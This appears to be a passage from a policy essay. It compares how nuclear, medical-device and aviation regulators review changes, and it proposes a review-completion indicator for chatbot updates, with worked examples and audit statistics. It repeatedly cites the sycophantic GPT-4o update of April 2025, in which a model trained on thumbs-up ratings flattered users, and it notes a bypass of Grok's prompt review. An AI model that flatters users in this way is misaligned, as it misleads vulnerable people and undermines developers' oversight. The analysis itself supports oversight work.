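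- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident, or the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, that the report already covers
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident or malfunction
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
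- depart from the report's methods for calculating safety

The last criterion stops a company from making a change look safe by switching to a more favourable calculation. The company can adjust its existing method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious.

"More than minimal" leaves room for judgment. Companies once needed approval for any "unreviewed safety question", but in 1998 the Commission told its staff to draft a rule that allowed minimal increases in risk, according to the NRC (1999). Staff proposed treating an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it used no more than 10% of the gap between the existing calculated value and the regulatory guideline, unless a stricter guideline applied. For example, if an accident were calculated to expose people nearby to 5 units of radiation and the guideline were 25, the gap would be 20, so a change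 could add up to 2 units without approval. In 1999 an advisory committee told the NRC that the 10% figure lacked sufficient justification, although staff and industry had agreed on it. The committee also raised the problem of managing a series of such changes.

#### Records of changes made without approval

The company must write down why none of the criteria applied to each change that it evaluates and makes without approval. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changed procedures and of tests for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation.

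Companies need not include changes that screened out in that report, but inspectors can generally read the screening records and check whether the company was right to stop at screening. This lets them find mistakes in decisions that never reached the NRC, where a lenient company screening rule would otherwise do the most harm.

The regulation covers tests as well as permanent changes. Before a company tests running its plant in a way the safety report does not cover, it must evaluate the test against the same criteria. If a mistake has left the plant different from its description and the company doesn't correct the mistake, the company must review the difference as it would a deliberate change. Temporary alterations that support maintenance are exempt only if they last less than 90 days.

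The company compares each change with the safety report as updated, including changes it has made since the last formal revision. This is a weakness because the baseline moves with every change, so many minimal increases can add up to a large one.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a reactor licensing rule of more than 550 pages that includes two changes to this process (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). Companies could use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase. In its presentation, the NRC mentions this for the frequency of accidents and the likelihood of malfunctions. Companies with an acceptable programme for checking their calculation methods could also change some methods without the NRC review that is now required. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, gives 29 December 2026 as the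 expected date of the final rule, and the NRC's chairman told Power Magazine to expect it around the end of the year or early in 2027.

A numerical risk estimate is easier to check than an engineer's opinion, if the risk model behind it is good. Nuclear engineers can base their estimates on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no chatbot developer has published a comparable estimate of how often a given kind of update harms someone.

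### Medical devices

Manufacturers of many medical devices must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a premarket notification, called a 510(k), before selling a new device in the United States, showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After clearance, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use.

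Manufacturers and the FDA have sometimes disagreed about what "significantly" means. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) sets out a procedure for software, which is not legally binding. The manufacturer first considers its own intention. If it means to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it will probably need a new 510(k), even if the change is an improvement. Otherwise, staff work through these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

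| Question | Likely result if yes |
|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Record the decision |
| Does it only return the software to the specification of the last cleared device? | Record the decision |
| Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device does not effectively control? | New 510(k) |
| Does it create or require a new or altered safeguard against significant harm? | New 510(k) |
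| Could it significantly affect how well the device performs its medical function? | New 510(k) |

If the answer to every question is no, the manufacturer probably only needs to record its reasons. Significant harm includes death, permanent impairment and injuries that need professional treatment.

The FDA's examples show that a change may need only a record, rather than a new review, even if it is large or fixes a serious fault. A laboratory system that cuts barcodes short at an invalid character could attach results to the wrong patient. If the cleared specification already covered invalid characters, the manufacturer needs only to record the fix. A new company logo also needs only a record, even though it may affect many parts of the software.

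The FDA treats loosening a safeguard much more strictly. In one of its examples, a surgical robot stops moving when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The manufacturer widens this tolerance to reduce false alarms and concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe. The manufacturer still needs a new 510(k) because the change alters a control that prevents significant harm.

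If a device manufacturer decides that a change doesn't need a 510(k), a premarket submission to the FDA, and routine tests then produce an unexpected result, it must reconsider that decision. If a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must submit a 510(k) even if the test results are good. When a manufacturer makes several changes at once, it assesses each one separately and then all of them together.

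Software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics can't give their probability. If the overall probability of harm remains unknown, the FDA advises manufacturers to judge the risk by the severity of the possible harm alone. A developer that followed this advice would not dismiss a possible effect on suicidal users just because it seemed unlikely.

#### The fixed baseline

Each time a manufacturer changes a device, it must compare the new version with the one in its most recently cleared 510(k), even if it has made a dozen small changes since then without telling the FDA. Once the cumulative effect is large enough, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k), however trivial the latest change is.

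The new 510(k) should also describe earlier changes that didn't need a submission, if the first 510(k) would have covered those features. For example, a manufacturer that changed a warning label last year and the software this year should mention both. This lets the FDA see how much the whole device has changed since its last review.

All of this depends on good internal records. The FDA's quality rules require manufacturers to document every design change, whether they call it a patch, a hot fix or a tweak. The FDA has since replaced the quality regulation that the 2017 guidance cites, but in a note on its companion guidance it describes the international standard on which the new regulation is based as substantially similar to the old regulation.

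#### Approving future updates in advance

Manufacturers want to regularly retrain the AI models in some medical software. Filing a new 510(k) submission for every retraining would be slow, so since the end of 2022 American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Updates that follow the plan don't need a new submission.

In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommended that a plan for changes to an AI device have three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

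Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 92% of strokes in a test set that the developers never use for training. The manufacturer could not release a version that found only 90%. Adding tumour detection would fall outside the plan, so the manufacturer would have to use the ordinary procedure for that change.

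This approach suits frequent updates because the regulator examines the method once and the manufacturer can then use it many times. It works only for changes the manufacturer can describe beforehand and harms the agreed tests can detect.

### Aviation

A type certificate is the approval of an aircraft's design. An old design may not comply with safety standards that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has adopted since approving it. When a manufacturer wants to change the design, the FAA has to decide which of these newer standards the changed aircraft must meet.

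The procedure, simplified, is as follows:

1. The FAA decides whether the change is so extensive that it calls for a "substantially complete investigation" of the aircraft. If it is, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.
2. If not, the FAA decides whether the change is significant. A change that is not significant can usually meet older standards.
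3. If the change is significant, it and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of the application.
4. The manufacturer can still use an older standard for an affected area if the newer one would be impractical or would add little to safety.

The second and third steps come from 14 CFR 21.101, *Designation of applicable regulations*, often called the changed product rule. The FAA must consider a change together with all previous relevant design changes. A change automatically counts as significant if it does not keep the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it makes the assumptions behind the original certification invalid.

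The FAA explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) that it adopted this approach because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and making more changes to old ones. According to the FAA's 2013 notice, incremental changes had added up to significant differences from the original product. But the FAA's 2012 amendment clarified that a manufacturer has to show compliance only for the change and the areas it affects, not the whole aircraft.

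#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. The MAX had a software function called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS played a part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had applied the changed product rule. In October 2019 it reported that the process did not adequately assess how a design change would interact with existing systems across the aircraft. In its certification documents, Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The team recommended examining how every change affects the whole aircraft and its crew, and setting criteria for deciding when an old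 design can no longer support modern safety standards.

The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, shows how a label can affect classification. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which already adjusted the tail automatically.

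However, a special committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new type would not necessarily have made it safer. This is a good reason not to rely on full certification alone, since it would not have helped reviewers who still lacked an accurate description of what MCAS could do. The committee's conclusion doesn't weaken the review team's point about examining the whole aircraft, which regulators can do under either kind of certificate.

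### Applying the three systems to a personality update

A chatbot developer could borrow written screening from nuclear power, the fixed baseline from medical devices and the whole-product view that the Boeing 737 MAX inquiry recommended. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, HH, can again serve as the test case.

#### A written screening record

The table shows how a one-page screening record for HH might have looked, using only facts that OpenAI could have known before the release.

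| Question | Possible answer for HH | Source of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Could the change impair any behaviour that the company has promised? | Yes. Rewarding thumbs-up ratings could encourage flattery, which the Model Spec prohibits | Nuclear power |
| Does it alter a control that prevents harm? | Possibly. A new reward signal could leave the existing ones with less influence | Medical devices |
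| Did any test produce an unexpected result? | Yes. Expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Medical devices |
| Are the assumptions behind the review still valid? | Doubtful. The user trial treated approval as a sign of quality, but OpenAI had trained the model to win approval | Aviation |

Any one of these answers would be enough to send HH to full review. OpenAI did review HH, so the added benefit would have come from recording why it needed review. A record that named flattery as the behaviour at risk would have given reviewers a strong reason to test for it.

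These answers are easier to write with hindsight. In April 2025 someone might have written "no adverse effect expected". But that person's name and reasoning would have been on file, and a colleague could have challenged the reasoning before the release.

If OpenAI applied the NRC's treatment of tests, it would also complete the screening record before a user trial, not just before the general release. Its trial of HH exposed a small share of ChatGPT's users to a personality that the company had not fully assessed.

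#### A fixed baseline

Under the FDA's approach, OpenAI would have compared HH with the last version of GPT-4o that had passed a full review, rather than with HH's flattering predecessor, GG. The last fully reviewed version was probably the one in the August 2024 system card.

The 2024 review had produced no sycophancy score to compare with, so OpenAI would have had to run a new test on the old version, as it later did with GPT-5. Developers should therefore keep the last fully reviewed version in working order, even after users have moved on. It would also make sense to compare each update with the version it replaces, since a sudden jump between the two helps engineers find the cause.

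A developer could abuse this system by resetting the baseline without a thorough review. A medical device's baseline moves only when the FDA clears a new version, but a company that reviews its own chatbot could do a light review, call it a full one and measure later changes against the latest model. The log of changes should therefore record when the baseline moved and which tests justified it.

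#### A view of the whole product

Like the MAX, HH was a revision of a product that had already changed many times. The lesson from the MAX inquiry is to test the complete chatbot, with its system prompt, memory and other features, in long conversations with realistic users. Testing the retrained weights alone could miss flattery that appears only when the chatbot's memory contains a user's hopes and fears.

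The aviation rule about assumptions is useful here too. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. Such a shift in use can make a model's safety analysis out of date even if nobody changes the model. A developer could treat the shift as a reason for a new full review, just as it would a new reward signal.

### Where the comparison breaks down

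#### Model behaviour has no full specification

A nuclear engineer can look up how quickly a valve must close. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits sycophancy but doesn't define how much praise for a mediocre poem is too much, so staff who screen an update can't always tell whether it impairs a promised behaviour.

A developer can partly solve this by turning its main promises into test scores with limits. For example, it might send an update to full review if the rate of flattering answers rose more than two percentage points above the fixed baseline. Following the nuclear rule on calculation methods, the developer shouldn't switch to a more lenient scoring model in the same update. But the limits would cover only behaviours that someone had thought to measure.

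The missing specification also makes it risky to copy the FDA's exemption for repairs. A developer could say that retraining a model that flatters users just returns it to the Model Spec and so needs no review. Engineers can often repair one function of ordinary software without changing the others. The FDA notes that unintended changes are more likely in code without clear boundaries between its parts, and a language model's weights have hardly any such boundaries. For example, OpenAI's training reward for one optional personality also led the model to mention goblins in answers that didn't use that personality.

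For the same reason, a chatbot developer can't safely limit its tests to the areas a change affects, as an aircraft manufacturer can. After retraining a model, the developer has to assume that any behaviour may have changed until a broad comparison suggests otherwise.

#### Updates are frequent

A nuclear company may take up to two years to report its changes to the NRC. Chatbots change so often that a developer would need to keep its records almost continuously.

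The workload of screening is probably manageable. If a developer makes 200 changes a year and each record takes an hour, the total is about 25 working days. But staff who complete four forms a week may start copying answers from the last one, so spot checks by someone outside the team matter.

A plan like the FDA's for AI devices could handle routine updates. A developer might approve in advance any adjustment to emoji, formality or length of answer, as long as the scores for flattery, coldness, refusals and emotional reliance stay within set limits of the fixed baseline. A new reward signal would fall outside the plan and go to full review. The plan would need an expiry date, because last year's tests may not cover how people use the chatbot now.

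#### There is often no licensing regulator

When a nuclear company's evaluation shows that a change meets one of the criteria, the company must get the NRC's approval before making it. A chatbot developer at the same point usually asks its own managers, because no American agency licenses general chatbots and the new state laws on AI require reports on some updates but no approval. The developer can set the threshold, apply it and decide what happens next, while hoping to release the update.

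An internal committee can do part of a regulator's job if it can block a release and does not report to the team that built the update. An outside auditor could read a sample of the records afterwards, as the NRC's inspectors do. Neither is as strong a check as a regulator that can refuse permission, though the FAA had that power over the 737 MAX and still depended on Boeing to describe its changes accurately.

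## Defining a launch for a review-completion indicator

The public depends largely on what chatbot developers report about their own reviews. A review-completion indicator would let outsiders compare those reports from one quarter to the next, but only if they know exactly what the developer counted.

### Published proposals

No AI developer appears to publish such a figure, and the indicators that researchers have proposed mostly measure how dangerous a model is or how well its protections work, not how many updates the developer reviewed in time. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends key risk indicators, chiefly a model's capabilities but also outside signals such as growing use of language models for cybercrime. It also recommends control indicators, such as how easily testers can jailbreak the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades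 companies partly on whether they set thresholds for risk indicators.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) contains the closest proposal for updates, which is that developers should disclose or re-evaluate a change if it triggers a rule about capability, drift in behaviour or altered components. The paper also scores nine developers on 29 questions about version names, change logs, safety evaluations and related matters, and they averaged 44% of the available points. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model users receive is the one described in the safety report.

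That scorecard measures disclosure and not review, so a good score is no substitute for a completion figure.

The chemical industry offers a better template, because a plant that changes a pump or a control program has a similar problem. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, recommends two percentages in CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*. For one, auditors sample completed change reviews and calculate the share that followed the site's procedure in full. For the other, they look for changes that bypassed the procedure:

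share of changes using the procedure = reviewed changes ÷ (reviewed changes + changes that bypassed review)

The denominator includes changes that somebody had to look for. CCPS suggests searching maintenance orders, project documents and changes to control software, and interviewing staff. An AI developer could search its deployment logs, prompt history, router settings and list of user trials.

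*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, proposes measuring the share of plant changes that had an adequate risk assessment beforehand and the share that were authorised before the work began.

### The exact definition

For a chatbot developer, the figure for a quarter could be:

completion = launches whose required review the developer finished before any user received them ÷ all launches that first reached a user in that quarter

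A launch counts toward the quarter in which its first user receives it. If the developer used the review date instead, a launch without a review would have no date and would be left out of the count.

"Any user" includes people in an A/B test and volunteers in an early trial, but not testers whom the developer has engaged to look for faults. Developers use A/B results to decide on the general release, so they can't finish the whole review before the A/B test. The review therefore needs two approvals. The first comes before the trial begins, after staff have finished the tests for harm and the expert testing. The second comes before the general release and takes the trial's results into account. The launch counts as complete only if both approvals came in time.

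A review is finished when all of these are true:

1. The developer has run every required test on the version that users will receive.
2. Staff have recorded the results, including the bad ones.
3. Someone has answered in writing each concern that a tester raised.
4. A named person with the power to refuse has approved the launch.

If engineers change the system prompt after testing, they will be releasing a version they haven't tested. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update reopens only the parts of an evaluation whose conditions or assumptions it changes, and that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes and on how opaque the change is. A reworded instruction about emoji might need an hour of tests, while a retrained model would need nearly the whole evaluation repeated.

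A developer can also finish a review, find a problem and release the update anyway. It should therefore publish, next to the completion figure, how many launches it released despite a failed test and how many it stopped. The completion figure counts only launches that reach users, so without the number stopped, a company would get no credit for stopping a launch, which is the most useful thing a review can do.

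CCPS suggests replacing the yes-or-no score with a grade, so that a review satisfying 20 of 25 requirements scores 0.8. This would help managers see which steps staff skip. A grade is less suitable for the published figure, because a review that omitted only the most important test would still score 0.96.

### One quarter, four results

Suppose a developer makes 50 changes in a quarter.

| Kind of change | Number | Full review | Light check | No review |
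|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship releases | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-training updates | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Router change (1), prompt edits (30) and serving changes (13) | 44 | 0 | 10 | 34 |

The developer could truthfully report any of these figures:

| What counts as a launch | Review required | Finished in time | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship releases | Full | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Any new weights | Full | 5 of 6 | 83% |
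| Every change | Full | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| Every change | Full for new weights, light for the rest | 15 of 50 | 30% |

The 100% figure omits the most worrying fact in the example, that users received a retrained model nobody had reviewed. The 10% figure makes the developer look reckless for not having experts review a reworded greeting for weeks. Counting only new weights measures retraining fairly but misses prompt edits.

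The 30% figure covers the most updates, but it combines two very different completion rates. The developer finished 83% of the required full reviews and only 23% of the light checks. If it ran light checks on the other 34 small changes, the combined figure would rise to 98% while the retrained model remained unreviewed. A developer should therefore publish a separate completion rate for each tier of review, with the underlying counts.

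#### Weighting by users

A launch that reaches everyone matters more than one that reaches a few thousand people, so a developer could also count the users each launch reached instead of the launches themselves. Suppose the developer has 100 million users, and each flagship reached 10 million of them, each reviewed update reached 20 million, and the unreviewed update reached all 100 million. The reviewed launches add up to 80 million out of a total of 180 million, so completion for new weights is 44% instead of 83%.

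The weighted figure is worth adding but would be a poor replacement. It would give hardly any weight to a specialised biology model with 5,000 users, even though a single user might be enough to cause a disaster. It would also give a trivial edit to the default prompt as much weight as a retrained default model if the developer applied the edit across both tiers.

### How small declines add up

A developer can complete every review while its model's behaviour steadily worsens. Suppose the developer allows the rate of flattering answers to rise by up to 3 percentage points per release, and five updates in a row each add 2 points. Staff flag nothing, and the developer reports five out of five reviews completed, although the rate has risen by 10 points. If staff had compared each update with the model as it was before the first one, the second update would have shown a rise of 4 points and failed.

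Small declines are easy to dismiss as chance. If about 10% of answers are flattering and staff test 500 conversations with each version, the standard error of the difference (how much it typically varies by chance) is about 1.9 percentage points. An engineer could reasonably dismiss a 2-point rise in flattery as noise, but not a 10-point rise, which is more than four times its standard error.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem for programs that diagnose disease. In one simulation, each proposed version was a little worse on one measure of accuracy and slightly better on another, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. The original program found 78.8% of the sick patients. The final program found 71.5% when the approval rule compared each version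 only with the last approved one, and 77.9% when the rule compared each version with the original.

But a fixed baseline can let bad versions through when the original program is poor. In another simulation, the original found only 69.7% of sick patients, and later versions first improved, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Nearly all of them were acceptable compared with the original, so the rule approved bad versions along with good ones.

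| Each new version had to be acceptable compared with | Sick patients found at the end, steady decline | Sick patients found at the end, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Only the last rule did well both times. Feng and colleagues studied simulated classifiers with two clear measures of success, so the exact numbers are of little use for judging chatbots, but the reasoning still applies. Suppose a developer cuts flattering answers from 15% to 5%, and a later update raises them to 14%. The update is 1 point better than a fixed baseline of 15% but 9 points worse than the best earlier version, so staff should make both comparisons.

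The choice of measure matters as much as the baseline. *RADE* (2026) proposes sending a fixed set of requests to consecutive versions and calculating the share whose type of outcome changes, for example from answering to declining. This is easy to automate and would reveal an unannounced change in what a model refuses. But, as the paper warns, it can't detect changes in the content of answers. A frank reply and a flattering one both count as answers, so a model that had begun to flatter everybody could score zero.

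### Auditing the screening decisions

Under a tiered system, a developer can do the most damage by giving a dangerous change only a light check. In the example, screening keeps 44 changes a quarter out of full review, or 176 a year. An auditor can't redo all of these decisions but can pick 60 at random and judge each one again without seeing the developer's decision.

Suppose the auditor finds no mistakes. If the true share of wrong decisions is *p*, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones in a row is

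(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

For *p* = 5%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 60 decisions is 0.046. An error rate of 5% or more would therefore produce at least one mistake in the sample over 95% of the time, so an auditor who finds none can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. When a sample contains no mistakes, dividing 3 by its size gives approximately this upper limit. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 decisions without a mistake. A single mistake among the 60 would raise it to nearly 8%.

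Because 60 is about a third of the list, the exact limit is slightly lower, at 7 wrong decisions out of 176. This is evidence against general carelessness, but it doesn't rule out a single disastrous mistake. If only one of the 176 decisions was wrong, the sample has a 34% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore also examine changes that reached the most users, preceded a burst of complaints, or were hard for staff to classify. These extra cases must stay out of the error-rate calculation because they aren't a random sample.

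It also makes sense to draw 15 decisions each quarter instead of 60 at the end of the year. The total is the same, and the auditor may catch a careless team months earlier.

All of this assumes that the list of changes is complete. If staff make 20 prompt edits without recording them, a sample from the list will miss all 20. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's prompts. The software that deploys a change should therefore log it automatically, and the auditor should compare the log with what is running.

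### Relabelling and other ways to raise the figure

The developer in the example could improve its results without doing any more reviews. If it calls the unreviewed post-training update a "minor improvement" and moves it to the light tier, completion of full reviews rises from 83% to 100%. Completion of light checks falls only from 23% to 22%, which hardly anyone would notice.

A definition based on how the developer made a change is harder to manipulate than one based on the change's importance, because there is a record of whether engineers trained the weights, but calling a change "minor" is a matter of opinion. A developer may still have good reasons to move a change to a lighter tier. Someone outside the product team should approve each move before the test results arrive, and the company should publish the number of moves.

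The developer can also inflate its completion rate by combining changes. If it bundles its 34 unchecked small changes into one release and counts that as one launch, the denominator shrinks from 50 to 17 and combined completion rises from 30% to 88%. Splitting changes into more launches also inflates the rate. Twenty extra punctuation edits, each with a quick check, would turn 15 out of 50 into 35 out of 70, or 50%.

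Feng and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with medical software. They wanted to measure bad approvals as a share of all approvals, but a manufacturer could inflate the total by switching back and forth between two equally good models. So they divided instead by the number of versions that had proved better than the previous best, which is much harder to inflate. Chatbot developers can't copy this directly, because many legitimate updates aren't meant to improve a score. They can count each recorded change to weights, prompts, routing or serving once, however they package it, and ignore edits that restore an earlier text.

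Comparisons between companies will remain unreliable even if nobody cheats, because one team may rewrite a prompt in one step while another makes the same revision in ten. A company's own figures over time are more informative, provided it recalculates the old ones whenever it changes its definition of a launch.

### Emergencies and doubtful cases

An emergency fix may have to reach users before its review is finished. If the developer counts the review as complete because it was finished later, staff have a reason to call every rushed edit an emergency. If the developer counts the fix as an ordinary failure to complete review before launch, staff may hesitate to repair a chatbot that is harming people.

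A separate category avoids both problems. Suppose two of the 34 unchecked changes were urgent prompt edits that staff reviewed within three days. The developer would report 15 changes reviewed on time, 2 emergencies reviewed afterwards and 33 not reviewed. HSE treats authorisations after the event as a useful warning, since they show where the need for quick changes may be creating danger. One or two emergencies a quarter would be unremarkable, but if a third of all prompt edits were emergencies, either the product would be in serious trouble or staff would be abusing the category.

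Temporary changes should also count as launches. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework*, written for companies that handle hazardous materials, covers large, small, permanent and temporary changes. Under this guidance, designated, competent people should approve each change before it takes effect.

Someone must also decide cases that fit no category. Suppose the developer moves its free users to a smaller model that it reviewed a year ago for a different product. Nobody has trained new weights, yet millions of people will get different answers. The product team should not decide such cases alone, because it wants to release the change and will look better if the review is light.

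Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a team of launch engineers for ordinary software who advise product teams, audit their work and sign off on launches they consider safe. Google gives these engineers incentives to put reliability ahead of other goals. An AI developer could give a similar team the final word on doubtful cases, with a deadline of a day or two. If the team doesn't answer in time, the change should go to the heavier tier. Otherwise, a product team could get a lighter check by asking when the launch team is unlikely to meet the deadline.

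### Scoring the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 would probably have counted as complete. It had new weights, so it needed a full review under any sensible tiering, and OpenAI did review it before release. The only doubtful condition is the written answer to the testers' concerns, though a note explaining that users liked the new version might have been enough.

The indicator would therefore have given no warning, so a developer should publish its risk coverage as well. If a developer lists 12 harms that a personality update could cause and tests for 9, its risk coverage is 75%. The developer should also name the 3 untested harms so that readers can better judge the gap.

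The list should draw on the company's published promises, users' complaints, past incidents and other developers' evaluations, not only on the people who write the tests, who will tend to list what they already measure. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so a list based on it would have included that harm, which had no deployment test.

Google keeps its launch checklist short by asking staff to justify every question, ideally with a previous launch disaster. This is a good way to remove pointless questions, but it would have been less helpful here. An AI developer that waited for a disaster would have added a sycophancy test only after the GPT-4o update had gone wrong.

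A measure of what happened after release would help too. HSE pairs each measure of whether staff followed a safety procedure with a measure of whether the procedure worked. For plant changes, it counts the times equipment fell below standard because of a deficient change. A chatbot developer could report the share of launches it had to withdraw or urgently correct within 90 days. The GPT-4o update would have been counted in that share less than a week after its release.

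However, the version that replaced it would have passed, even though it also flattered users, because OpenAI kept it in use. CCPS mentions a related problem with its measure of safe restarts after a change, since some faults appear only long afterwards. A low rate of withdrawals can mean that launches are safe or that nobody is looking for problems, so it is best read together with risk coverage.

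### A candidate definition

The following definition is based on the effect on users and not on a model's name:

*A launch is any change to a live product that could alter the answers, actions or protections that users receive. It begins when the first user receives the change.*

The tiers then determine how much review each launch needs.

| Tier | Changes | Review before the first user |
|---|---|---|
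| Full | New weights, new tools or powers to act, a weakened safeguard, or any change that fails its light check | All relevant tests, expert testing, written answers to concerns and independent approval |
| Light | Prompt edits, router changes, serving changes, and retraining within a plan approved in advance | Automated comparison with the last fully reviewed version and the best earlier one, plus a second person's approval |
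| Not a launch | Changes that can't affect the model's input, its output or the filters, such as a new menu colour | A log entry |

The light check also screens for changes that need full review. If a new prompt makes the model much more flattering, the comparison moves the edit to full review, even though its author thought it harmless. In the example, all 50 changes are launches, and the developer would report 5 out of 6 full reviews and 10 out of 44 light checks completed.

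Researchers have proposed similar tiers for robots. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends targeted tests for minor changes and a new evaluation of the whole system when a change affects its core behaviour or physical authority. It also warns against releasing an update merely because average benchmark scores have improved.

Improvements count as effects under this definition because users learn when to trust a system. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) call a change materially relevant if it is significant enough in the setting where the system is used to bear on whether users are justified in relying on it. A doctor who has learned that a program misses small tumours may double-check its negative results. If an update fixes that fault but introduces a different one, double-checking those results protects her less, even if the program is now better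 on average.

Ferrario and Hatherley argue for a threshold for disclosing updates to users, because announcing every update would overwhelm them. Review needs a lower threshold than disclosure. Automated tests can examine 44 small changes in a quarter, but few users would read 44 notices.

#### Weak points

The word "could" is very broad. xAI didn't expect a code update to bring back Grok's old instructions, so a developer can't rely only on its engineers' sense of what might affect the model. It would need to keep an up-to-date list of the components that feed into the model's answers.

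The light check also measures only effects that someone has written a test for, so a prompt edit that caused a new kind of harm would pass and stay in the light tier.

Counting accidental changes as launches gives developers a reason not to look for them. When a developer discovers that a server fault altered its model's answers last month, it should add the change to that month's count as an unreviewed launch, which lowers the indicator. A company that monitors its product well will find more accidents than a careless one and may report worse results. Publishing accidents separately, with the time taken to find each one, would make the indicator fairer.

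#### The burden on staff

The most serious objection is that engineers are likely to sidestep a process they consider too burdensome or not useful enough, especially when they are in a hurry, as Google found with launch reviews. A published percentage could make this worse, since the easiest way to reach 100% is to make the light check so short that no update can fail it. Staff would tick 44 boxes a quarter and have less time for the six launches that matter most. A critic could reasonably prefer to count only new weights, because experts could do six reviews properly and an auditor could read them in full.

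The best reply also comes from Google, which counts any new code that causes an externally visible change as a launch and sometimes has up to 70 launches a week. At that rate, it would have about 900 a quarter, compared with 50 in the example. Google copes by offering simplified procedures for common kinds of launch and by keeping its checklist manageable. At one point, adding a question required a vice president's approval.

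Google's launch reviews show that a broad definition can work at high volume, but they are mostly about reliability. When a review is too light and a service crashes, people notice within minutes. A company may take months to discover that a light check missed a chatbot's growing tendency to agree with delusional users, and its completion figure will remain high in the meantime.

The objection is therefore convincing against expert review of all 50 changes, but less so against automated checks. A developer can test whether its checks are worth counting by planting faulty prompt edits among the real ones. If the light check misses most of the faulty edits, the 10 completed checks in the example mean very little, and the developer would do better to report only the six launches with new weights until it improves the check.
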